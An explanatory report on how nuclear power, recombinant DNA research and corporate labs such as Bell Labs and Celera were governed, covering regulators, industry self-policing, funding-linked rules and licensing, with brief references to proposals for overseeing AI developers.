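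The NRC decides who may build and run a reactor. It can now fine an operator more than $300,000 a day for each violation, and it can change, suspend or revoke a license or order a plant to shut down at once. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget. At least two resident inspectors work full time at every operating plant. The NRC's predecessor tried resident inspectors from 1974, and the NRC adopted them as policy in 1977, according to Lochbaum (2014) in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Some people want to copy this arrangement by placing evaluators inside AI companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that developers submit a safety case before a large training run, much as nuclear operators do for a plant.

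Some evidence suggests that careful licensing improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer license reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The reviewers may have made those plants safer, but the companies that went through long reviews may also have differed in other ways.

### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours while a light in the control room suggested the valve had closed. Operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material.

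President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported that October. It concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not interfered with the emergency cooling. But it did not blame the operators alone, because their training was poor, their instructions were confusing, and more than a hundred alarms had gone off in the first minutes.

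The Kemeny Commission also found that the industry had an earlier warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

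Kemeny's group criticized the NRC just as harshly, saying that its staff concentrated on equipment and tended to assume any plant that met the rules was safe. The group recommended putting a single administrator in charge of the agency, but Congress did not do this. The group also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

### The industry inspects itself

Utility executives founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of 1979. Every company that runs or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States joined. In 2007 INPO had about 360 staff, a third of its technical staff on loan from the industry, and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Utility executives fill its board.

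About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant, including reactor operators and other specialists from rival companies. They watch maintenance work and crews' responses to simulated emergencies, and judge whether managers welcome bad news. INPO writes the standards with the industry, and many are stricter than the NRC's rules. The team lists the plant's strengths and weaknesses, the company commits to specific repairs or changes, and the next team checks whether it made them.

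Since the 1980s INPO has also graded each plant, from 1 for excellent to 5 for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced. It gives the grade to the company's chief executive in private. The public never saw the grades, but according to Rees's 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, INPO's president showed them once a year to a room full of chief executives, including those with poor grades, with each company's name beside its result.

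Insurance adds some financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, insures the plants against damage. It can read INPO's reports and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Liability insurers also reward good performance. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, reported that these insurers could cut a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. But the sums are small. The average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, so a 30% increase would cost $330,000 a year, less than a large reactor usually loses in a day of unplanned shutdown.

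INPO's strongest penalty is to suspend a member, which it had not done as of 2007. Suspension would make it hard for the company to get insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the only provider. The industry's private penalty therefore depends partly on a government rule.

Both sides have to keep the reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly to visiting colleagues. The industry has defended this confidentiality firmly. In 1989 INPO's president complained to the NRC about what he considered the misuse of plant performance indicators for regulation (Taylor, 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*). A watchdog group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.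 People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out what the industry's own inspectors think of it.

### Better numbers

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none. The capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, rose from 63% to a median above 91%. Radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

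The figures are INPO's own, but shutdowns and output are easy to count and hard to hide. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the NRC also issued many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators got better simulators, and companies learned to refuel faster. Capacity factor also mainly measures production rather than safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down cannot reach a high one.

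### Hostages and the regulator behind them

Rees attributes the industry's success partly to its shared fate. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Each company's future depended on its worst competitor, so each had reason to inspect the others and accept inspection in return. The insurance pool also tied them together financially, since all owners pay for one owner's accident. Because utilities had regional monopolies at the time, they lost little by sharing what they knew.

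Rees also describes an industry that came to share a sense of what a responsible operator does, so that executives felt ashamed of a bad grade even when outsiders could not see it. Skeptics reply that self-policing worked only because the NRC could close a plant that ignored its peers. Rees largely accepts that INPO needed the NRC's backing, and the clearest evidence for this comes from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

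In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, drew up improvement plans, but problems continued. In March 1987 the NRC confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The practice was widespread and had gone on for some time, and supervisors knew about it (NRC 1988, testimony to the Senate). On March 31 the agency ordered both reactors shut down.

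INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. In early 1988 his criticism of management became public, and the company's chief executive and president both left within months. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and did not let the first reactor restart until 1989.

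INPO identified the decline first, more than two years before the order, but its private pressure did not fix it. The NRC had the power to end the decline, but it had been slow as well. In 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls, and the agency did not cite the plant for a safety violation.

### Davis-Besse, where both checks failed

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, had a much more dangerous problem in 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked for years through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel. In March, workers found that the acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, which was under very high pressure.

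INPO had evaluated the plant regularly, and the NRC had resident inspectors there. After cracks were found at other plants of similar design in 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to make Davis-Besse shut down for inspection by the end of that year. FirstEnergy, the owner, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that the wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision.

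FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million in a settlement with federal prosecutors, and juries convicted two people of misleading the agency about earlier inspections. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. INPO called the case "a defining moment" for the industry and told every American plant to study it. The case is strong evidence against relying on either the NRC or INPO alone, and it shows that the two can fail together. Both depended heavily on what the company told them. The NRC also gave weight to the company's finances, almost thirty years after Congress had separated safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power.

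### Does a profit motive make plants less safe?

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities whose prices were set by state regulators sold about half of American reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this with a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in safety at each sold reactor with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. This removes the effects of national trends and of any lasting differences between the two groups.

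Hausman counted unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and measured workers' radiation exposure. All of these improved at the sold plants compared with the others, even though the sold plants were producing more electricity. Hausman suggests that owners selling at market prices had a stronger reason to prevent breakdowns, because they lost their profit whenever a plant was closed, while a regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers. But this incentive depends on a regulator who will close an unsafe plant, and it may fail for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

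The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reworked the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors. They found a much weaker effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Neither study found that the sales made plants less safe, but the data cannot show directly whether the sales changed the risk of a rare catastrophe.

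Most of the utilities that sold plants were private companies too, so the study is better evidence about how owners earn money than about public and private ownership. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, offers a rough comparison. It also runs reactors under NRC license, and in 1985 it had to shut down all five because of safety problems. Some stayed closed for years. Public ownership did not prevent bad management there, but unlike the weapons plants, TVA's reactors had an outside regulator that could hold them to the same rules as private ones.

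### Less inspection, new companies

The government is now reducing its role in this system. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cited better performance since 2000 and instructions from Congress and the president. Resident inspectors will stay, but with narrower tasks. By 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks that test their security while the NRC observes, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

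An NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the agency to show that its changes, which include 27 new sets of rules, would not weaken safety. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asked what results would make the NRC restore a dropped rule.

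Self-policing may be weakest among the newest companies. Jeff Place of INPO said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO has had little contact with some developers of new reactors, many of whom plan very small ones. Reactors below 100 megawatts are also outside the insurance pool, so their owners would not have to pay for an accident at another company's plant.

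## Recombinant DNA and safety rules tied to public grants

The biologists who learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s worked mostly in universities, with ordinary laboratory bacteria and enzymes. Unlike the utilities that ran the first commercial reactors, they needed no license or government-owned fuel, and they depended on the federal government mainly for money. The government therefore attached its safety rules to research grants, so the rules did not cover companies that relied on private capital.

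### The scientists' own pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their main chromosome. A scientist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, mixes it with DNA from another organism, such as a frog, and puts the joined loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes, which is how companies later produced human insulin. The foreign DNA is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), a history by an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

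The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*. He gave up the plan after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that other scientists were asking for plasmids to try the same kind of experiment.

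Berg called a small group together at MIT in April 1974, and its open letter appeared in *Science* and *Nature* that July. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that lacked them, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids. It also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international conference. The group could not punish anyone who ignored the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Few laboratories could do the work then, and their scientists mostly knew one another, so a violator would have had trouble publishing the results.

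About 150 scientists from 15 countries, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975. The scientists recommended that most experiments go ahead under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the technique had no practical application yet. Companies therefore had little to lose from the pause in some experiments, which had lasted about seven months before the meeting. Genentech, the first company founded to make products with recombinant DNA, started in 1976.

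### What NIH required

An NIH advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

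The guidelines also used biological containment, an idea from Asilomar. Its lowest level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain. For EK2 and EK3, scientists altered the strain further so that it would probably die outside the laboratory, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. NIH had to approve the evidence for this. Riskier experiments needed stricter physical and biological containment. A scientist who inserted random pieces of primate DNA, for instance, could choose P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. NIH banned some experiments, including the release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

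Each university had a biosafety committee to review its experiments, and NIH's own committee considered the riskier ones. The NIH committee began with 14 members, all scientists. In 1978, it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university also had to put two outsiders on its own committee. Anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published the proposals for comment, debated them in open meetings and revised the guidelines about every three months. Outsiders could follow these decisions far more easily than the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work.

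NIH could suspend or end a grant if its rules were broken. From 1978, those rules covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such research, even work that somebody else paid for. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding.

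The system still relied on scientists to report their own violations. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of this only months later, from a journalist at *Science*.

### Companies outside the rules

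The first guidelines did not mention private industry. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to ensure that all researchers followed them. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which concluded in 1977 that existing law did not clearly apply to all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new law to cover companies.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, and more than 100 witnesses testified. No bill reached the floor of either chamber. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones and whether a new commission should take over from NIH. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and they had new evidence from a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own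 bill that autumn.

Some cities and states did pass laws. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of residents studied the issue. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their recommendations in February 1977.

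The Cambridge ordinance bound anyone who did recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it, which the NIH guidelines could not do. It did not drive the industry away, and Biogen, an early biotechnology company, opened a laboratory there in the early 1980s. Two other Massachusetts municipalities, Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Princeton in New Jersey, and the states of New York and Maryland also made the NIH rules binding. Elsewhere, a company could legally ignore them.

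### Voluntary registration

In January 1980, NIH offered these companies a way to comply voluntarily. A company could register experiments, ask for advice on the guidelines and have NIH check that the company's biosafety committee had the right members. NIH promised to protect any trade secrets it received. Companies needed that protection, but it also kept the details from the public.

By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees, according to Talbot. More than 200 American companies were then working on biotechnology, but some of them did not use recombinant DNA, so the rate of compliance is unknown. Registration was also weak evidence that a company followed the rules, because NIH checked who sat on a committee but did not inspect the laboratory. Companies without grants had no funding to lose if they broke the rules after registering.

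Companies still had reasons to cooperate. A company that had ignored widely accepted safety standards would have been in a weak position if an accident led to a lawsuit. Companies that wanted to sell drugs also needed good relations with federal officials. Several asked NIH for permission to grow recombinant bacteria in batches larger than 10 liters, which its guidelines restricted, and NIH approved plans for making insulin, growth hormone and interferon. These requests show that leading companies followed the rules where they expected government attention, but they are weak evidence about small firms or early-stage work.

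### Regulating the product

The White House filled part of the gap in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, without asking Congress for a new law. Existing agencies would judge each product by its characteristics and intended use, rather than by whether its makers had used recombinant DNA. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture crops and animal vaccines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and some microbes.

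These laws also applied to privately funded companies. In 1985 a California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, injected altered bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland building without EPA's approval. The bacteria lacked a protein that helps frost form on crops, and the company wanted to sell them to farmers. After the tests became public in 1986, EPA suspended the company's permit for a field trial and fined it $20,000.

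Agencies could regulate genetically engineered products only where an existing law applied. The Department of Agriculture regulated most engineered crops as possible plant pests, because developers often used DNA from a plant-infecting bacterium to insert new genes. In 2011 the department concluded that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant grass from the lawn-care company Scotts, because Scotts had used no such DNA. The existing laws also did little to control research inside a company's laboratory before there was a product to approve.

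### Privately funded work on dangerous germs

This gap matters most today for gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that may make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The research can help scientists develop vaccines and predict outbreaks, but a germ that escaped could start an outbreak. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who holds listed germs or toxins must follow federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that this is the only overarching federal program in the field with enforceable legal penalties, and that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

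A 2022 dispute showed how hard it can be to trace who paid for an experiment. Scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of infected mice. NIH officials asked why they had not heard about the plan in advance. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself, although NIH grants had helped develop the tools. Boston's public health commission had approved the work, so a city had again reviewed research that the main federal funder had not.

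In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal funding. He also asked for a legislative proposal within the same period to supply any powers the government lacked. He signed the order a day before a 2024 policy on research with dangerous germs was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and told officials to replace that policy within 120 days.

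The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent board to review proposals that come close to it. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report such research every year when someone else funds it, but agencies will treat the reports as proprietary where appropriate. The policy does not ban the privately funded work.

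Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though officials may count a refusal against them if they later apply for federal money. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that stopping this research at every US organization would require a new law. More than eight months after the strategy was due, the government left the question of private funding to a working group.

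Biologists disagree about the ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research. ASM, the main US society of microbiologists, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). If the society is right, the policy could also push some work toward private laboratories, where federal officials would know less about it.

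Two later steps have the same limit. In August 2026, NIH proposed to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all research on biohazards, including unaltered germs. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), it extends them to everything done at an institution that receives any NIH money, and asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance elsewhere. In November, the White House issued a policy on companies that make DNA to order, whose products could help someone build a virus. Grant recipients will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders of 50 or more DNA letters and verify their customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but private buyers can still use an uncertified supplier, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

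Companies started screening DNA orders themselves. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the years after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when private organizations wrote screening software for voluntary use. Careful suppliers now have to compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. Leaders of American DNA-synthesis companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement to screen, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the think tank FAI. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American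 Biotech*. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a screening law.

### Restraint or a small hazard?

Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories over more than ten years, and that nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. Admirers of Asilomar credit the scientists' restraint for this record, but the experiments may never have been very dangerous, in which case the record would have been just as clean without a pause.

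Events after 1978 favor the second explanation. NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted many others, while the number of laboratories grew. If containment had been holding back a serious danger, accidents should have become more common, but they did not. Unregistered companies, which nobody was checking, caused no known outbreak either.

The pause was still reasonable, because nobody in 1974 could be sure that the risk was small. It was short, did little harm and gave scientists time to agree on precautions. But most of the research that justified relaxing the rules came later, under guidelines that NIH could loosen as the evidence improved. The experience therefore supports adjustable rules more than voluntary pauses.

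A pause by influenza researchers was a harder test, because influenza viruses can cause pandemics. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, leading laboratories agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then ended it themselves, although other scientists still thought the work too dangerous. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments from October 2014 to December 2017, but it could only ask privately funded laboratories to pause theirs.

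## Bell Labs and Celera, two corporate laboratories

NIH could attach safety rules to university research because it funded much of that research. It could not do the same at AT&T, whose customers paid for its research through their telephone bills. AT&T's laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, the tiny electrical switch that modern computers depend on, and then taught other companies how to make it. Half a century later Celera, a company founded to sequence the human genome, sold access to its results and restricted what customers could do with them.

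### A monopoly that could afford basic science

In the mid-1950s AT&T controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) did research for the whole group, known as the Bell System.

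Under rate-of-return regulation, regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a limited profit on its investment. The company could therefore recover research spending through telephone charges and had little to gain from cutting it. The Bell System spent a steady 2% to 3% of its revenue on research from 1966 to 1982.

When Bell Labs opened in 1925, its managers could not tell which science would help the telephone business, so they paid for a wide range of it. By 1950 it employed 6,000 people. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the US total in those professions.

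During the Second World War, the US government also increased its funding of research at Bell Labs and elsewhere on semiconductors, the materials used in transistors, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*. Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military projects in those years, including radar, and the Bell System later ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. AT&T owned Bell Labs and chose most of its research, but the armed forces knew the laboratory well and relied on it.

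### A week's notice to the military

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated a working transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. It could amplify an electric current, which had previously required a larger and less reliable vacuum tube. Bell Labs kept the invention secret for six months and applied for patents in June 1948.

Bell Labs' managers expected that the armed forces would want better radios and might want to keep them from other countries. On June 23, 1948, research director Ralph Bown showed the transistor to a group of officers and told them that he would give the press the same demonstration the following week. He did not ask for permission, so the officers, as Brattain later said, "had to take action if they wanted to stop it." According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), Bown and Mervin Kelly, the head of Bell Labs, did not want to make it easy for the military to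 classify the device.

Some officers thought the transistor should stay secret until the services understood its uses, but nobody raised an objection with Bell Labs. The press conference went ahead on June 30 and got modest coverage, though scientists were more impressed. Seymour Benzer, a member of a Purdue University group that was also trying to build a transistor, told Brattain after a demonstration in July, "We had no idea of this," according to PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999).

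Private ownership gave Bell Labs the chance to move first, but the law mattered more. Nuclear weapons data was secret by law from its creation, but the transistor was not, so officials had a week to act if they wanted to keep it secret. They had used secrecy orders readily in wartime. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) counted 110 patents by the transistor's research group published by 1952, 27 of which had been delayed by wartime orders.

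### Teaching the competition

Western Electric began licensing other companies to make transistors in 1951, according to the Linda Hall Library. That September, Bell Labs held a symposium for engineers working on military uses. In April 1952 it invited more than 100 people from about 40 companies to a nine-day course on manufacturing, which included a tour of Western Electric's transistor plant in Pennsylvania. More than 30 companies then bought licenses on standard terms, paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

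The military at first classified the proceedings of the 1952 course, which covered manufacturing methods, even though the invention itself was already public. Bell Labs later published them in two volumes that engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

Historians give several reasons for AT&T's generous licensing of the transistor. The Justice Department had sued the company in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment, and high license prices would have drawn attention to its market power. Engineers also hoped to learn from others, and Jack Morton, who led the effort to mass-produce transistors, argued that the Bell System would benefit from improvements made elsewhere. AT&T was also the country's largest buyer of telephone equipment, so cheaper and better transistors would cut its costs no matter who made them.

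Nagler and colleagues tried to measure what the licenses and courses achieved. They used citations as a rough count of later inventions, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had received equally many citations before 1952. After the licensing began, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of what the matched patents received. The exact size of this increase is doubtful because hardly any other invention of the time was comparable to the transistor. The effects of the licenses and the training also cannot be fully separated. But citations did not rise further when royalties ended in 1956, which suggests that access and teaching mattered more than price.

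Sony and Jack Kilby were among those who benefited. Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed the transistor in 1953 and made pocket radios with it. Kilby attended a Bell course and later helped invent the integrated circuit.

### The 1956 consent decree

In its 1949 lawsuit, the government sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Department of Defense opposed this because it relied on Bell Labs. With the department's support, AT&T got the case frozen in early 1952, on the grounds that the company was needed for the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Attorney General Herbert Brownell invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson supported the company, writing that the loss of Western Electric would be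 "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

The two sides settled on January 24, 1956, with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces as its own order. AT&T had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, except to three large companies that already exchanged patents with it. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but had to license them to anyone who applied. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

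The settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, its equipment maker. A House subcommittee that investigated the settlement called it "devoid of merit" in 1959 because the equipment monopoly had survived. The government had been both AT&T's prosecutor and one of its most important customers, and its interest as a customer had prevailed. A private developer that the armed forces depend on may therefore be harder to break up than one that sells only to the public.

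### More inventions, but not in telephones

Watzinger and colleagues used citations to estimate the decree's effect on later inventions. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from other owners, by year, field and earlier citations. Until 1954, the two groups received almost the same number of citations. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more often than they would have without the decree, judging by the matched patents. The increase started a year early, probably because AT&T's offer had already made the outcome likely.

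A general boom in electronics could have produced the same pattern, so the economists looked at companies that gained nothing from the decree. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had access to Bell's patents, and the decree excluded them. These three and a fourth company that shared patents with Bell did not cite Bell's patents more often after 1955, which makes a boom an unlikely explanation.

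After the decree, young, small companies and individual inventors cited the Bell patents 32% more often, compared with 6% for everyone else. Such firms had few patents of their own to trade for a license, so they had the most to gain from free access. The economists estimate that the extra inventions were worth at most $5.7 billion, a figure that assumes none of them would have existed without the decree. The increase in citations lasted until about 1961, when many of the patents expired, according to *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version of the study.

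Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The government sued again in 1974. The Department of Defense intervened for AT&T a second time, but the case led to the company's breakup in 1984.

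AT&T continued its research after losing its royalties on old patents. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, though it concentrated more on telecommunications, the only business AT&T could still enter. A company without a regulated income might have reacted differently.

### Celera and the public genome project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international, mostly publicly funded effort to read the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. At first, US policy gave its laboratories six months to release their data. In February 1996, the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Funding agencies had made these Bermuda Principles formal policy by early 1998, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). A laboratory that held back its data then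 risked trouble with its next grant application, as did one that broke the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers formed Celera to sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project responded by moving its deadline up to 2003 and promising a rough draft before then, so that most of the genome would be freely available sooner. Many observers credit Celera's arrival for the faster schedule. Both sides published drafts in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing while the public project continued.

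Celera published its draft in the journal *Science*, which normally required authors to share their data fully. Many scientists objected when the journal agreed to an exception. California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* lists the terms. Academic researchers could download a limited amount of data each week for free if they registered and promised not to pass it to competing database companies. They could publish and patent what they found. To get the complete data on disk, they needed a senior university official's signature. Scientists at companies could look at the data but not use it commercially. *Science* kept a complete copy in case Celera broke its promises.

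Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for full commercial access to its data, and universities paid between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory, according to Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a license.

Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release the same sequences by 2003. Venter said of the drug companies, "They didn't want to wait for it." Celera's exclusive hold eventually covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known. Public laboratories ended it by sequencing the genes again, 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, so no court or regulator had to order Celera to release anything.

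### What two years of restriction cost

Williams used this history to study whether Celera's terms had slowed later research. The simplest comparison was between Celera's genes and 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. By 2009 the average Celera gene had appeared in 1.2 papers about its links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for the average public gene. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

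This gap could be misleading, because public laboratories had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. She also followed the same genes over time and found that the number of papers on a Celera gene jumped in the first year after its sequence became public.

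Her cleanest test compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar interest beforehand, so which genes spent an extra year under Celera's terms was close to random. Researchers soon published about both groups at the same rate, but for years afterward they knew less about the genes released in 2003. Overall, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

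The restrictions may have discouraged academics too, though Celera formally let them use the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Companies had to describe a product idea to Celera to get a license, which worried them because Celera was developing products of its own.

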